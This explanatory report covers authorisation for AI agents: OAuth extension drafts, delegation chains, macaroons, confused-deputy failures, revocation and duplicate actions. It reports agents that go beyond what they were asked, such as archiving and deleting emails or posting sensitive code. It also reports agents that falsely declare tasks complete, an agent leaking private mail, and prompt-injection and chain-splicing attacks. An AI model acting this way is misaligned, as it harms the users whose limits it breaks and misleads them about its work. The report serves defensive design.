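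Cross App Access may not identify the agent either. The "act" field is optional, and the draft doesn't specify how to process the credential that would identify an actor. Parecki and colleagues caution that an app's identity is no substitute for the actor's. The booking service might therefore be able to identify the scheduling app that acted for Alice, but not which of the app's agents did so.

The method also requires both applications to trust the same identity provider. It can connect Alice's agent to services her employer uses, but not to Bob's calendar if their employers use separate login systems and neither company's services accept the other's logins.

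### Which of these are standards?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes OAuth and the proposals to extend it. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless somebody renews it. A working group can adopt a draft and revise it, and if the IETF approves the result, it becomes an RFC. A new standard has the IETF's approval even though its initial status is called "Proposed Standard".

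The header of Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft can mislead readers because it includes the name of the Web Authorization Protocol working group. The IETF lists the draft as an individual submission, now expired and archived. Cross App Access is further along in the IETF process. It began as an individual draft, Parecki's *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant* (2025), and the working group issued a call to adopt it in August 2025. The May 2026 version is a working group document, though still a draft.

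Newer individual drafts address some of the gaps. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) says that existing standards supply useful parts, including the "act" field, but no consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of token. In *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to combine several OAuth extensions, and say that a system should carry evidence of the user's consent, among other things.

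| Proposal | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange (Jones and colleagues) | Approved standard, 2020 | Fields that name the person and the agent |
| Rich Authorization Requests (Lodderstedt and colleagues) | Approved standard, 2023 | Permission for a specific operation |
| Cross App Access (Parecki and colleagues) | Working-group draft, May 2026 | Approval by an employer's policy |
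| Agent on the consent screen (Senarath and Dissanayaka) | Individual draft, expired February 2026 | Consent tied to one agent |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Individual draft, April 2026 | One way to represent actors in different tokens |
| Details of request types (Zehavi) | Individual draft, June 2026 | A way to look up what a service accepts |
| Integration framework (Liu and colleagues) | Individual draft, July 2026 | A combination of OAuth extensions, with evidence of consent |

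A developer can therefore use approved standards to issue a token that lets Alice's calendar agent book one room for at most $200, but no approved standard in the table requires the server to show Alice the agent's name before she agrees.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Two months later, South and colleagues criticised it for offering optional access controls but no broader management of identity. MCP has since gained authorisation rules based on OAuth. In the June 2025 revision, these rules are optional, but a server that follows them must accept only tokens issued for it and may not pass a client's token to another service. This prevents a token for a calendar from also being used to access a booking service. The rules don't require a token to name the agent separately from its user.

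The OpenID Foundation's 2025 white paper recommends delegation over impersonation but sets no requirements. NIST's 2026 concept paper and the post that followed it are not standards either. The proposed project would leave external agents for later, so it would not at first help a service recognise an agent from a company it has never dealt with.

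## What happens to authority when an agent passes work on?

Alice's agent could book the room itself, but it hands the job, along with part of the authority Alice gave it, to a third agent, the booking agent. The booking agent may pass on some of the work, for example to an agent that handles payments. The sequence of people and agents through which authority passes is called a delegation chain.

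Attenuation is the rule that authority can stay the same or shrink along the chain, but never grow. Let G₀ be the set of requests that Alice herself may make to the booking service, G₁ the requests she lets her agent make, and G₂ the requests her agent lets the booking agent make. Attenuation requires

G₂ ⊆ G₁ ⊆ G₀.

Each request includes details such as the price and date. If Alice allows her agent to take any room up to $200, her agent may let the booking agent take a room up to $150 on 14 October, but not a room for $240. The limit also binds the payment agent, even if Alice has never heard of that agent.

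The rule covers only authority passed down the chain. The booking agent probably has other customers, who may have given it authority that Alice's agent never had.

### Adding restrictions without asking the server

An authorisation server can enforce attenuation by issuing a narrower token at each step, but then an agent has to contact the server whenever it passes on work. Alice's agent could instead keep its token to itself and relay every request, but that would make it a bottleneck. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting the server.

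A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and one signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly produce the right code without the key, or recover the key from the code. Macaroons use each code as the key for the next one. The chain for Alice's room has two steps after the initial setup.

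1. **Setup.** The booking service has a secret root key K. It picks an identifier n and computes s₀ = HMAC(K, n).
2. **Service to Alice's agent.** The service adds the caveat c₁, "price ≤ $200", and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). It gives Alice's agent n, c₁ and s₁.
3. **Alice's agent to the booking agent.** Alice's agent adds the caveat c₂, "date = 14 October", and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂). It gives the booking agent n, c₁, c₂ and s₂, but keeps s₁ to itself.

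When the booking agent asks for a room, the service recomputes the chain from K. If the result matches s₂, nobody has altered the caveats, and the service checks that the request satisfies each of them. The table shows what the booking agent can do to the macaroon.

| What the booking agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletes the date | The signature no longer matches, and making a new one requires s₁ |
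| Changes $200 to $400 | The signature no longer matches, and making a new one requires s₀ |
| Adds "price ≤ $400" | The signature is valid, but both price caveats apply, so the limit is still $200 |
| Adds "price ≤ $150" and passes the macaroon on | The next agent can spend at most $150 |

The service accepts a request only if it can confirm every caveat, so it refuses any request with a caveat it doesn't recognize. A caveat that limits each request to one room can't by itself stop two agents with copies of the macaroon from booking one room each.

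Some caveats require proof from somebody else. Alice's agent could add a caveat that requires confirmation from an app on Alice's phone. The agent creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies in the caveat, one for the app and one for the booking service. The booking agent sends the app its copy with the condition. If Alice confirms, the app uses the key to sign a second macaroon, which might be valid for only a minute, and the booking agent presents both macaroons to the service. The service decrypts its own copy of the key and uses it to check the app's signature. The service and the app need no prior arrangement with each other, which is useful when they belong to different organisations.

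A macaroon works for anyone who has it unless its caveats tie it to a particular holder. Without that restriction, if a prompt injection gets Alice's agent to send out its own macaroon, the recipient can do everything that agent could do at the booking service. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the root key, and anyone with the root key can rewrite the caveats. So the booking agent can't tell whether the macaroon from Alice's agent is genuine until it tries to use it. A variant with public keys avoids this problem. Madden (2024), in slides on using macaroons with OAuth, lists the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to adopt them.

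Somebody also has to choose the caveats. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that selects scopes by how well their meaning matches the task and enforces them with macaroons. The cryptography prevents later agents from expanding a scope, but it can't correct an initial scope that was too broad.

### What a service may conclude from earlier actors

A macaroon with only these two caveats doesn't record who passed it on, but an OAuth token can do so through nested "act" fields. If the authorisation server records each step, the booking agent's token might contain the following:

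```
{
  "aud": "https://rooms.example.com",
  "sub": "alice@company.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "calendar-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "bookings:write"
}
```

The outer "act" names the current actor, and the most deeply nested one names the earliest. Jones and colleagues require that a service consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are "informational only".

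| Question for the booking service | What the token allows it to conclude |
|---|---|
| Whom is the request for? | Alice |
| Who is making it? | The booking agent |
| Does the permission cover bookings? | Yes, according to the top-level scope |
| Who passed the work on? | The calendar agent, according to the server; the service may log this |
| May the service refuse because it distrusts the calendar agent? | No |
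| Did the calendar agent set a limit of $200? | The token doesn't show this |

The rule against using earlier actors makes sense if the server has already put every restriction into the top-level fields. The service then doesn't need to work out what each agent in the chain was entitled to pass on. But the rule also lets an agent the service has blocked send its work through one the service accepts, because the service may not refuse the request on the basis of the nested entry.

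The delegation history depends on the server's checks. In February 2026, a message to the OAuth working group described a possible weakness called "delegation chain splicing", in which a compromised intermediary gives the server a token for the person and a token for the agent that don't belong together. In reply, Ayesha (2026) asked whether the server has to check both the "may_act" field and the token's intended audience, or whether either check is enough. The exchange concerns the standard and doesn't show that anyone has carried out the attack.

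### A signed record of each step

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new field, `delegation_chain`, to go alongside the nested `act` field and address three gaps in it. The new field lists the delegation steps from most recent to earliest. Each step's record names the agent that passed authority on and the agent that received it, gives the time, and carries the authorisation server's signature.

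| What "act" leaves out | What the draft adds | Is it required? |
|---|---|---|
| The limits set at each step | A scope or a detailed policy in each record | Optional |
| Evidence that the agent passing on the work agreed to do so | That agent's own signature | Recommended |
| A way to pause and ask the person | An approval page where the user can review the delegation | Optional |

Alice's server might pause to ask for her approval when her agent first uses the booking agent, when the operation is risky, or when the work moves to another organisation. It may skip this step if she has already given a standing authorisation.

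The agent's signature protects against a compromised server inventing a delegation. But the draft doesn't require this signature, the limits or any sign that the server asked Alice. A booking service that wants this evidence would have to require it itself.

Each step must have a scope equal to or narrower than the one before (attenuation), so passing `bookings:write` unchanged through five agents is allowed. A server can easily check this when scopes are lists of words, but detailed policies are harder to compare. Liu and colleagues allow several policy languages and leave the method of comparison to each implementation. To confirm that a new policy is no broader than the old one, the server must establish that the old policy already permitted every request the new one permits. It may not be able to do this if the policy language is expressive.

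The draft covers only linear chains of delegation. It leaves to future extensions the case where two paths meet, such as when Alice's agent gives work to two agents that both pass it to a third.

The IETF lists the draft by Liu and colleagues as an individual submission with no formal standing. The first version is dated 6 June 2026 and expires on 8 December. A competing draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), is also an individual submission, dated 15 June. It defines six ways to preserve a history of actors, which differ in part in how much of the history they disclose. This matters to Alice because a full history lets every service on the path see which agents she uses.

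A more general proposal for carrying identity and authorisation between organisations has advanced further. The IESG (2026), the IETF's steering group, asked for final comments by 11 May on making it a Proposed Standard. The proposal could carry Alice's identity and permission to another company's server, but Liu and colleagues point out that it doesn't define a record of each delegation.

### Checking the chain at the time of each request

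A token's contents stay the same after the server issues it. *Overlaying Governance*, a June 2026 paper by two researchers at Huawei, instead treats delegation as a contract whose conditions a system checks every time an agent acts. A condition might be "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware". The paper sets six requirements, which the table applies to Alice's booking.

| Requirement | In Alice's case |
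|---|---|
| Agents have their own identities and act only under a user's delegation | The booking agent doesn't log in as Alice |
| People and agents hand on work through delegation, with constraints and a purpose | Her agent passes on a room booking, not her whole account |
| Access rules include delegation and scope | The service checks both for every request |
| The system keeps a record that people can trace | Alice can find out which agent booked the room |
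| Decisions take account of circumstances | The permission might work only during office hours |
| The system reuses existing access rules | An agent can't book a room that Alice herself may not book |

The framework represents permissions as a graph, in which people, agents and resources are points and the relationships between them are links. In an ordinary graph of this kind, Alice may edit a document because a link makes her its owner. The framework overlays links for delegation and scope on the existing graph and leaves the old rules unchanged. An agent's request then has to pass both sets of rules:

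Allow = (the user has permission) ∧ (every delegation from the user to the agent is valid now) ∧ (the resource is within scope).

Under the first condition, an agent loses access as soon as its user does. The third limits which resources an agent can access instead of listing permitted operations, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. The paper argues that this is more practical because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do.

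The evaluation consists of formal proofs and speed tests. One proof concerns whether existing rules are preserved, and another whether agents' authorisation is sound. The speed tests measure how much time the added checks take on large synthetic graphs. They can't show whether people would set sensible delegations or whether the recorded relationships would be correct.

The approach suits a company that already keeps its permissions in such a graph. Alice's case is harder because her agent, the booking agent and the booking service may belong to three organisations. Somebody would have to maintain a graph that all three trust, or each organisation would have to query the others' graphs. A macaroon avoids this problem because it contains its own restrictions.

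### Whether an agent should pass work on at all

A delegation can satisfy attenuation and still be a bad idea, for example, if the booking agent has exactly the right permission but is careless with refunds. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a task, which requires clear roles and some basis for trust. An agent can do a job alone, use a subordinate agent whose abilities it knows, choose an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one, and these options differ in cost and risk.

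Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as sending an external email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. They call barriers at such points "liability firebreaks". Alice's agent might let another agent search for rooms freely but require clear acceptance of responsibility before that agent pays a non-refundable deposit. Tomašev and colleagues also note that tasks which need a lot of background expose more private information. An agent needs only a date and a price to look for a room, so the search is easier to hand to a less trusted agent than the scheduling is.

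Their main worry about long chains is what they call the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions an agent carries out without question. Suppose Alice asks for "somewhere quiet to meet Bob". Her agent asks the booking agent for a small private room, and the booking agent asks a third agent for the cheapest room with a door. Each request looks harmless, but Alice may get a storeroom. No agent exceeds its authority, so checks on tokens and caveats don't detect the problem.

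Tomašev and colleagues propose "dynamic cognitive friction", in which an agent should recognise when a permissible request is ambiguous enough to query, and then challenge the agent that sent it or ask a person. They acknowledge that current models may not do this readily because they tend to comply with instructions. This ability would be useful, but it depends on the model's judgement, whereas a macaroon's price limit applies whether or not the model detects a problem.

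### The confused deputy

Attenuation prevents the booking agent from receiving more authority than Alice's agent had, but the booking agent can still ask Alice's agent to use its greater authority on the booking agent's behalf.

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes this kind of failure in a story he calls "nearly true", about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write in that directory. Users could also name a file where the compiler would put debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

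The compiler had authority from both the operators, who let it write statistics, and the user, who let it write debugging output. It had no way to indicate which authority it was using for which file. Hardy points out that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission.

Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a resource and permit its use. The operators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the output file. A user who couldn't write to the billing file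 would have no capability for that file, and so couldn't pass one to the compiler. Hardy had a stake in the argument because he was an architect at a company that built an operating system on this principle, but his explanation of the failure doesn't depend on that system.

The same thing can happen between agents. The booking agent isn't allowed to read Alice's calendar, so it asks her agent why she is busy on Tuesday, perhaps because of an instruction in a document. Alice's agent can read the calendar and tries to be helpful.

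| Check | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent checks the sender | Is this really the booking agent, and may it send messages? | Yes |
| The calendar checks the token from Alice's agent | May Alice's agent read this entry? | Yes |
| Alice's agent sends its reply | May the booking agent learn what the entry contains? | No, but nobody checks |

The failure occurs because no check connects the agent that reads the entry with the agent that will receive its contents. Every credential is valid, and every request comes from a party allowed to make it. Stronger authentication would only make those two facts more certain.

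*Agent-to-Agent Communications*, an account by the operator of a personal system with ten agents, describes how an agent with restricted access asked the owner's main agent for help. The main agent retrieved private email for it, and the contents ended up in the restricted agent's session. The operator first disabled messages between agents, then allowed them again with more controls. Each restricted agent now has a list of permitted commands, and the software stamps every message with its origin, which the agents can't forge. The main agent also has instructions not to share private mail with the others.

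All eight of the operator's tests passed, but they left the main weakness largely untested. In the three tests meant to send the main agent a forbidden request, the restricted agent refused to pass it on, so the main agent never had to decide whether to comply. The new command lists limit what the restricted agents can do themselves. The main agent still needs access to the owner's mail, and the stamp only helps its model recognise who is asking. The operator accepts that a restricted agent might still persuade the main agent to disclose something, but considers this unlikely enough to be a low risk.

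A more reliable defence is to pass the authority along with the request. If the booking agent asks about Tuesday, Alice's agent should use only the permission that came with that question. In OAuth, Alice's agent could exchange the booking agent's token for one addressed to the calendar, with a scope no wider than the original, and the calendar would refuse the request. If Alice's agent used its own token instead, the calendar would treat it as an ordinary request. Listing the booking agent as an earlier actor wouldn't help, because the calendar isn't allowed to refuse a request on that basis.

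This defence is too strict for some jobs, since a deputy is often useful because it can do things the requester can't. Alice's agent has to read her calendar to tell Bob's agent when she is free, so it needs a narrow permission of its own. An information-flow control system would also block the answer about Tuesday without a similar permission, called a release rule.

Capabilities also need care when a language model uses them. In Hardy's design, the programmer decided which capability the compiler would use for each file. A language model agent makes that choice as it runs, and a persuasive message may lead it to choose the wrong one. Software outside the model should therefore make the choice, or withhold Alice's broader permissions while the agent handles someone else's request.

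### Restrictions lost in translation

An agent can also receive too much authority when a system translates its permission badly. In the Zhou and Zhang example above, permission to send one summary to one person became a credential for sending any mail to anyone. Delegation creates more opportunities for this error because each organisation may describe permissions in its own terms.

Suppose Alice's server records permission for "one room, 14 October, at most $200", but the booking agent's company uses a server that recognises only `bookings:write`. The second server issues a valid token with that scope, and the agent books a room for $240. A check for whether authority has grown has to compare the actions each permission allows, because the two texts have no words in common.

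Zhou and Zhang's condition for preserving restrictions requires that Alice's policy permit every effect the controls allow. Controls that allow the $240 booking violate this condition even if no agent ever makes it. Blocking some rooms under $200 doesn't violate the condition, although it makes the agent less useful.

The condition assumes that the approved policy is right. If Alice's software recorded a limit of $2,000 instead of $200, the controls could enforce the policy perfectly and still allow more than she wanted. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the system to show the user the limits clearly and keep a record of the version she approved.

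Software can check the condition only if three assumptions hold. The policy and the descriptions of each tool's effects must be written in a language simple enough for a program to compare them. The translation of those effects into the policy's terms must not leave any out, so if it is unclear which resource a call will reach, the translation must include every resource it could reach. The agent must also be unable to bypass the controls.

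Describing the effects is the hardest part. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which would state what resources a tool may access, what data it may send and to whom, and what it may change. A contract that lists too many effects blocks legitimate work, and one that omits some lets unauthorised actions through.

When authority moves between organisations, the records Liu and colleagues propose could show the receiving server which limits applied before the translation and who authorised it. That server still has to enforce the $200 limit or refuse the job.

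A correct translation can also become wrong later. If the booking tool starts sending customers' details to an outside marketing service, its name and inputs may stay the same, and every existing token will still work. Zhou and Zhang conclude that the system must recheck the grant whenever a tool's behavior changes.

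## How is permission withdrawn or counted once work has begun?

A change in a tool is only one reason to check a grant again. Alice's booking agent can hold a token with a valid signature, the right scope and hours left before it expires, and still have no authority to book. As Zhou and Zhang point out, another agent may have used up what Alice allowed, an earlier attempt at the same booking may have succeeded, or Alice may have withdrawn the grant. None of these events changes the token, so the booking service has to learn of them some other way.

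### One room, two booking agents

Suppose Alice's agent needs to book a room quickly and gives the job to two booking agents, each with permission to book one room for up to $200. Both permissions satisfy attenuation, but if both agents book a room, Alice has two rooms and a bill of up to $400.

A shared count of the bookings left doesn't prevent this if both agents can read it before either changes it.

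| Order of events | Agent A | Agent B | Bookings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the count and finds one left | | 1 |
| 2 | | Reads the count and finds one left | 1 |
| 3 | Books a room | | 0 |
| 4 | | Books a room | −1 |

The remedy is to check the count and reserve the booking in one indivisible step. Let a be the number of bookings available, r the number reserved and u the number used. Alice's grant starts with a = 1 and r = u = 0, and the rules keep

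a + r + u = 1.

To reserve a booking, an agent asks the system to move one from available to reserved, and the system refuses if none are available. If only one is left and agent A's request arrives a millisecond before agent B's, A gets the reservation and B gets a refusal. A booking moves from reserved to used once it is confirmed, or back to available if it has definitely failed.

The booking service can keep this count if both agents use it and their tokens refer to the same grant. If the agents use different services, neither service has a record of the other's booking, so Alice's side has to keep the count and let only the agent with the reservation proceed. If A reserves the booking and then crashes, B can't use it. A time limit would free the booking for B, but A may have sent its request before it crashed, in which case B could make a duplicate booking.

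### When the first booking may have succeeded

Agent A asks a service to book a room for Alice and gets no reply before the timeout. A can't tell whether the request was lost, is still waiting in a queue, or led to a booking whose confirmation was lost. If A tries again, Alice may get two rooms, and if it gives up, she may get none.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on this problem in a simulation of six services, including billing and email. A hidden ledger recorded every action the services carried out over 25,930 runs. When a service had acted and only its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked for the result before trying again. When the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. Typically, the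 agent checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the original request also went through.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose the request times out at time t₀, and the agent always finishes the job within a further time T if the original request never runs. The agent must then send a second request by t₀ + T. Now suppose the original does run, at t₀ + δ, and that results take a time λ to become visible. If

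δ > T + λ,

the agent sees the same evidence as before when it has to decide, so it sends the second request and the action happens twice.

Waiting before checking works if the agent knows how long a request can be delayed. In Li's simulation, when the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to exactly one action in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait did so in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Models did better with no way to look up the result than with an unreliable one. Without a lookup, the strongest models usually asked a person and duplicated the action in 13% of runs, compared with about 30% with the unreliable lookup.

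Fixed operation identifiers, often called idempotency keys, avoid the need to guess. The agent attaches the same identifier to every attempt at one operation. The service carries out the operation at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, even if the delayed request arrives after the retry. When every service in the simulation accepted these identifiers, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original identifier caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent their first attempt without an identifier or, in two cases, invented a new one for the retry.

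A more thorough rewrite can defeat the identifier too. After a timeout, as Zhou and Zhang note, an agent may change the details, split the request or switch to another tool. Whether the service still recognises the operation depends on how the system creates the identifier. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses

k = hash(agent, action, payload, time period).

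If agent A rewords the meeting's title and calls the tool again, the payload changes and so does k. If agent B takes over the job, k changes as well. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key only from input fields that the tool specifies, and by default returns the first result for any repeat within 24 hours. If the title isn't one of those fields, rewording it doesn't change the key. But if the tool uses too few fields, Alice's genuine request for a second room that day may return only the first booking.

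It is safer to tie the identifier to Alice's one reserved booking than to the wording of a request. The table assumes that the first attempt succeeded and that the service rejects any request that reuses an identifier with different details. That rule comes from the payment company Stripe, and Li's simulation copied it.

| What the agent does after the timeout | Identifier computed from the whole request | Identifier tied to the reservation |
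|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request unchanged | No second room | No second room |
| Rewords the meeting's title | Second room | The service rejects the request |
| Picks another room at the same service | Second room | The service rejects the request |
| Goes to a different booking service | Second room | Second room, unless Alice's side stops the request |

Li suggests that the software around the model should fix the identifier and replace any that the model supplies on a retry.

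The reservation has to stay in place while the outcome is unknown, because the room may already exist. Agent B therefore has to wait until the service reports what happened to A's request. A's own report is poor evidence, because in Li's main experiment, agents that had duplicated an action still declared the task complete 90% of the time.

### What revocation can still stop

Alice falls ill and withdraws her permission to book a room, along with her consent to share her free hours with Bob. The effect depends on how far the work has gone.

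| Stage | What Alice can still stop | What revocation can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before her agent sends anything | The booking and the message to Bob | Nothing |
| While a booking request is pending | Retries, and the booking itself if the service can cancel it | A request the service is already carrying out and can't interrupt |
| After the service has booked the room | Further bookings | The existing booking, which somebody has to cancel separately |
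| After Bob's agent has received her free hours | Further messages, and new readings of her calendar | Use of the hours Bob's agent already has |

The pending stage is the most misleading, because several controls can report success while the work continues. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a controller gets confirmation that a task has been cancelled, revokes the original token and sees the local program exit. But a remote queue has already accepted a message from that program, and another worker can still turn a reservation into a completed action.

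*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that revoking permission during a task must interrupt the agents, because a check at the start can't catch a later revocation. Common software only partly supports this. According to *Airlock* (2026), the A2A protocol lets an operator cancel one task at a time but doesn't guarantee that the cancellation will work. The agent framework AutoGen can cancel some running tools but lets others finish, and CrewAI, another framework, has no stop command, only limits on time and iterations.

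Zhu and Wang propose putting a "fence" at the service that carries out the action. Once the fence is in place, the service rejects every request that depends on the withdrawn grant, including those already queued. Requests it accepted earlier need a signed record. The system may declare that the old authority has ended only when every service involved has supplied complete evidence. If evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout can't change that to success. In small tests on their own software, three runs without a fence let a late action through, and four runs with one rejected it. A booking service that offers no fence, no expiry and no way to query a request can't assure Alice that the old authority has ended.

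Once the room is booked, cancelling it is a new action that needs its own permission. If Alice withdraws all of her booking agent's permissions, it can't cancel the room either. She would do better to let it keep permission to cancel that one booking. Even then she may have to pay a fee, and even if she gets a refund, the service will still have charged her card.

Consent to sharing is harder to reverse. Alice can remove Bob from the permitted readers of her calendar, but a message that is ready to go will still be sent unless the system checks the list again before sending. She has to deal separately with any copies her own agents have kept, and she depends on Bob's side to delete the hours it already has. It therefore makes sense for her agent to delay a disclosure until the task needs it, even if she has already consented.

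### How services learn of a revocation

Alice's decision has to reach every service that would otherwise accept the old token. Systems can use short-lived tokens, check a token's status online at each request, or send notices down the delegation chain.

| Method | Delay | Cost | If a connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | Up to the remaining life of the token | Regular renewals, even if nothing has changed | The agent can't renew, so legitimate work stops too |
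| Online status checks | Almost none | A query for each request | The service must refuse the request or accept it unchecked |
| Notices | Usually the delivery time | A message to each recipient, plus confirmations and repeats | The service keeps accepting the token until the notice arrives or the token expires |

A five-minute token needs 96 renewals over an eight-hour job, while a one-hour token needs only eight but may stay usable for up to an hour after Alice revokes it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) cites a related design, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which an agent keeps its access only while the agent above it regularly proves that it is still active. When the proofs stop, agents further down the chain lose access within a limited time, if the design's assumptions about timing and keys hold.

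An agent's calls can still get through after a notice withdrawing permission has been confirmed as received. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested such notices on a system with eight gateways, programs that check agents' calls before passing them to tools. Two receivers each had to forward the notice to four gateways. The experimenters let one receiver confirm and store the notice but blocked it from forwarding anything. Its four gateways accepted all 112 calls that reached them, out of 225 in the whole test, and every accepted call took effect. When the notice was delivered normally, no calls got through. About half the calls got through in the blocked test because the blocked receiver served half the gateways, so that share doesn't show how often such failures occur in practice.

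The same team then revoked an agent's authority in the middle of its tasks. The gateways refused all 31 of the agent's later calls when they had applied the revocation, but when the notice reached the receiver and not the gateways, the agent made 344 more calls and changed files or databases 145 times. Alice's software should therefore wait for confirmation from the gateways. This confirmation is still incomplete evidence, so the team also checks for actions that took effect after the revocation.

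Repairing failed deliveries takes extra messages. In a simulation with the main route to 20% of 1,000 gateways blocked, a system with an independent repair route let through 0.9 outdated calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 for one that regularly polled a revocation log. With half the routes blocked, the repair system let through 1.7, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, against 6.0 for polling, and exceeded the study's preset limit. No method can inform a gateway that stays unreachable. For important operations, a system can pause new calls until the confirmations arrive or check each call online. A non-refundable payment justifies an online check, but a short-lived token is probably enough for a refundable room.

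### Agents with more than one source of authority

Alice may also have to decide which agents should lose access. Suppose she and Carol are organising the meeting together, and either of them may authorise a booking on their team's account. Both their agents have passed this permission to the same booking agent, which has passed part of it to a payment agent:

```
Alice → Alice's agent → booking agent → payment agent
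Carol → Carol's agent → booking agent
```

Alice now removes the link from her agent to the booking agent. Revoking everything below that link would also cut off the booking agent and the payment agent, although Carol still wants them to work. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should keep its access while at least one valid path from a source of authority still reaches it. If G is the graph of delegations and e is the removed link, the agents that lose access are

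T(e, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G without e),

which means those that some path reached before the removal and no path reaches afterwards.

| Link removed | Who loses access under VERA | Who loses access if everything below is revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent → booking agent | Nobody | Booking agent, payment agent |
| Booking agent → payment agent | Payment agent | Payment agent |
| Both links into the booking agent | Booking agent, payment agent | Booking agent, payment agent |

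The last row shows why a system must process simultaneous revocations together. Removing either link alone affects nobody, so a system that works out each removal separately and combines the answers would revoke nothing. In a test on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. If the payment agent belongs to another company and revocation stops at the company boundary, the agent keeps its access even after its last valid path is gone.

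VERA lets a service check the result without contacting a central server. The service needs signed delegations, a signed list of all agents with access, and a signed record of every delegation that each affected agent has accepted. These records prevent anyone from hiding Carol's link to make it look as if the booking agent has lost access. The guarantee covers only the revocations the service has seen, and it fails if an organisation signs contradictory records.

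Liu and colleagues replayed 500 runs of workflows built with the agent framework LangGraph. In all 320 selected cases where another path to the shared agent remained, VERA preserved that agent, while revoking everything below the link cut it off. This result follows largely from the rule. The tests of the signed evidence are more informative. The software rejected all 500 revocations by unauthorised parties and all 260 attempts to hide a delegation. Checking the evidence for a graph of 2,000 agents took about half a second, and this check runs once per revocation rather than on every call. The workflows were controlled examples, so the tests don't show how often real agents share authority in this way.

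The rule suits Alice and Carol because either may authorise a booking. If the team required both to agree, Alice's withdrawal should end the permission, and VERA would need a different rule. The booking agent may also have a request in progress that it made on Alice's authority. Zhu and Wang would let that request continue only after a new authorisation decision based on Carol's permission, so that work Alice no longer permits doesn't continue merely because the agent also works for Carol.

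VERA works out who should lose access but leaves delivery of the news to other systems. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the number of outdated requests as

v × (TTL + δ),

where v is the rate of requests, TTL is how long a service relies on a stored permission, and δ is the time a notice takes to arrive. At two requests a minute, with a five-minute TTL and a one-minute delivery time, a service might accept 12 requests after a revocation. If the service also enforces the shared limit, those 12 requests can book at most one room.

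## How well do current agents respect these limits?

Current agents often exceed limits that exist only in their instructions. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents went beyond the authority they were given in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across 286 tasks. Agents also disclose private information, mostly details that look useful for the task. Most of these tests had nothing outside the model to block a forbidden step, so they measure how a model behaves when a grant of authority or a privacy rule is only text.

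### Doing more than the task

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Emily asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotional emails. Emily loses nothing important, so the agent would pass a test for harm. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because she asked only for suggestions.

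They describe each task by a contract

A = (I, C, O),

where I is the user's instruction, C the criteria for completing the task, and O a list of actions outside the authority given. A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion in C, and exceeds its authority if it performs at least one action in O. The same run can do both. In one, the user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent found the right fix, but it also posted a reply from the user's account that contained sensitive code.

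The tasks are based on 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its authority. Zhang and colleagues tested four models on them, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Every task could be completed within the agent's authority. A simulated user answered questions and refused improper proposals, but never volunteered what the limits were.

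| Runs compared | Share that exceeded the authority given |
|---|---|
| Best combination (GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort) | 10.5% |
| Worst combination (GLM 5.3, high effort) | 26.6% |
| Low effort / high effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Forbidden action directly harmful / not harmful | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions / ordinary pressures | 17.6% / 23.5% |
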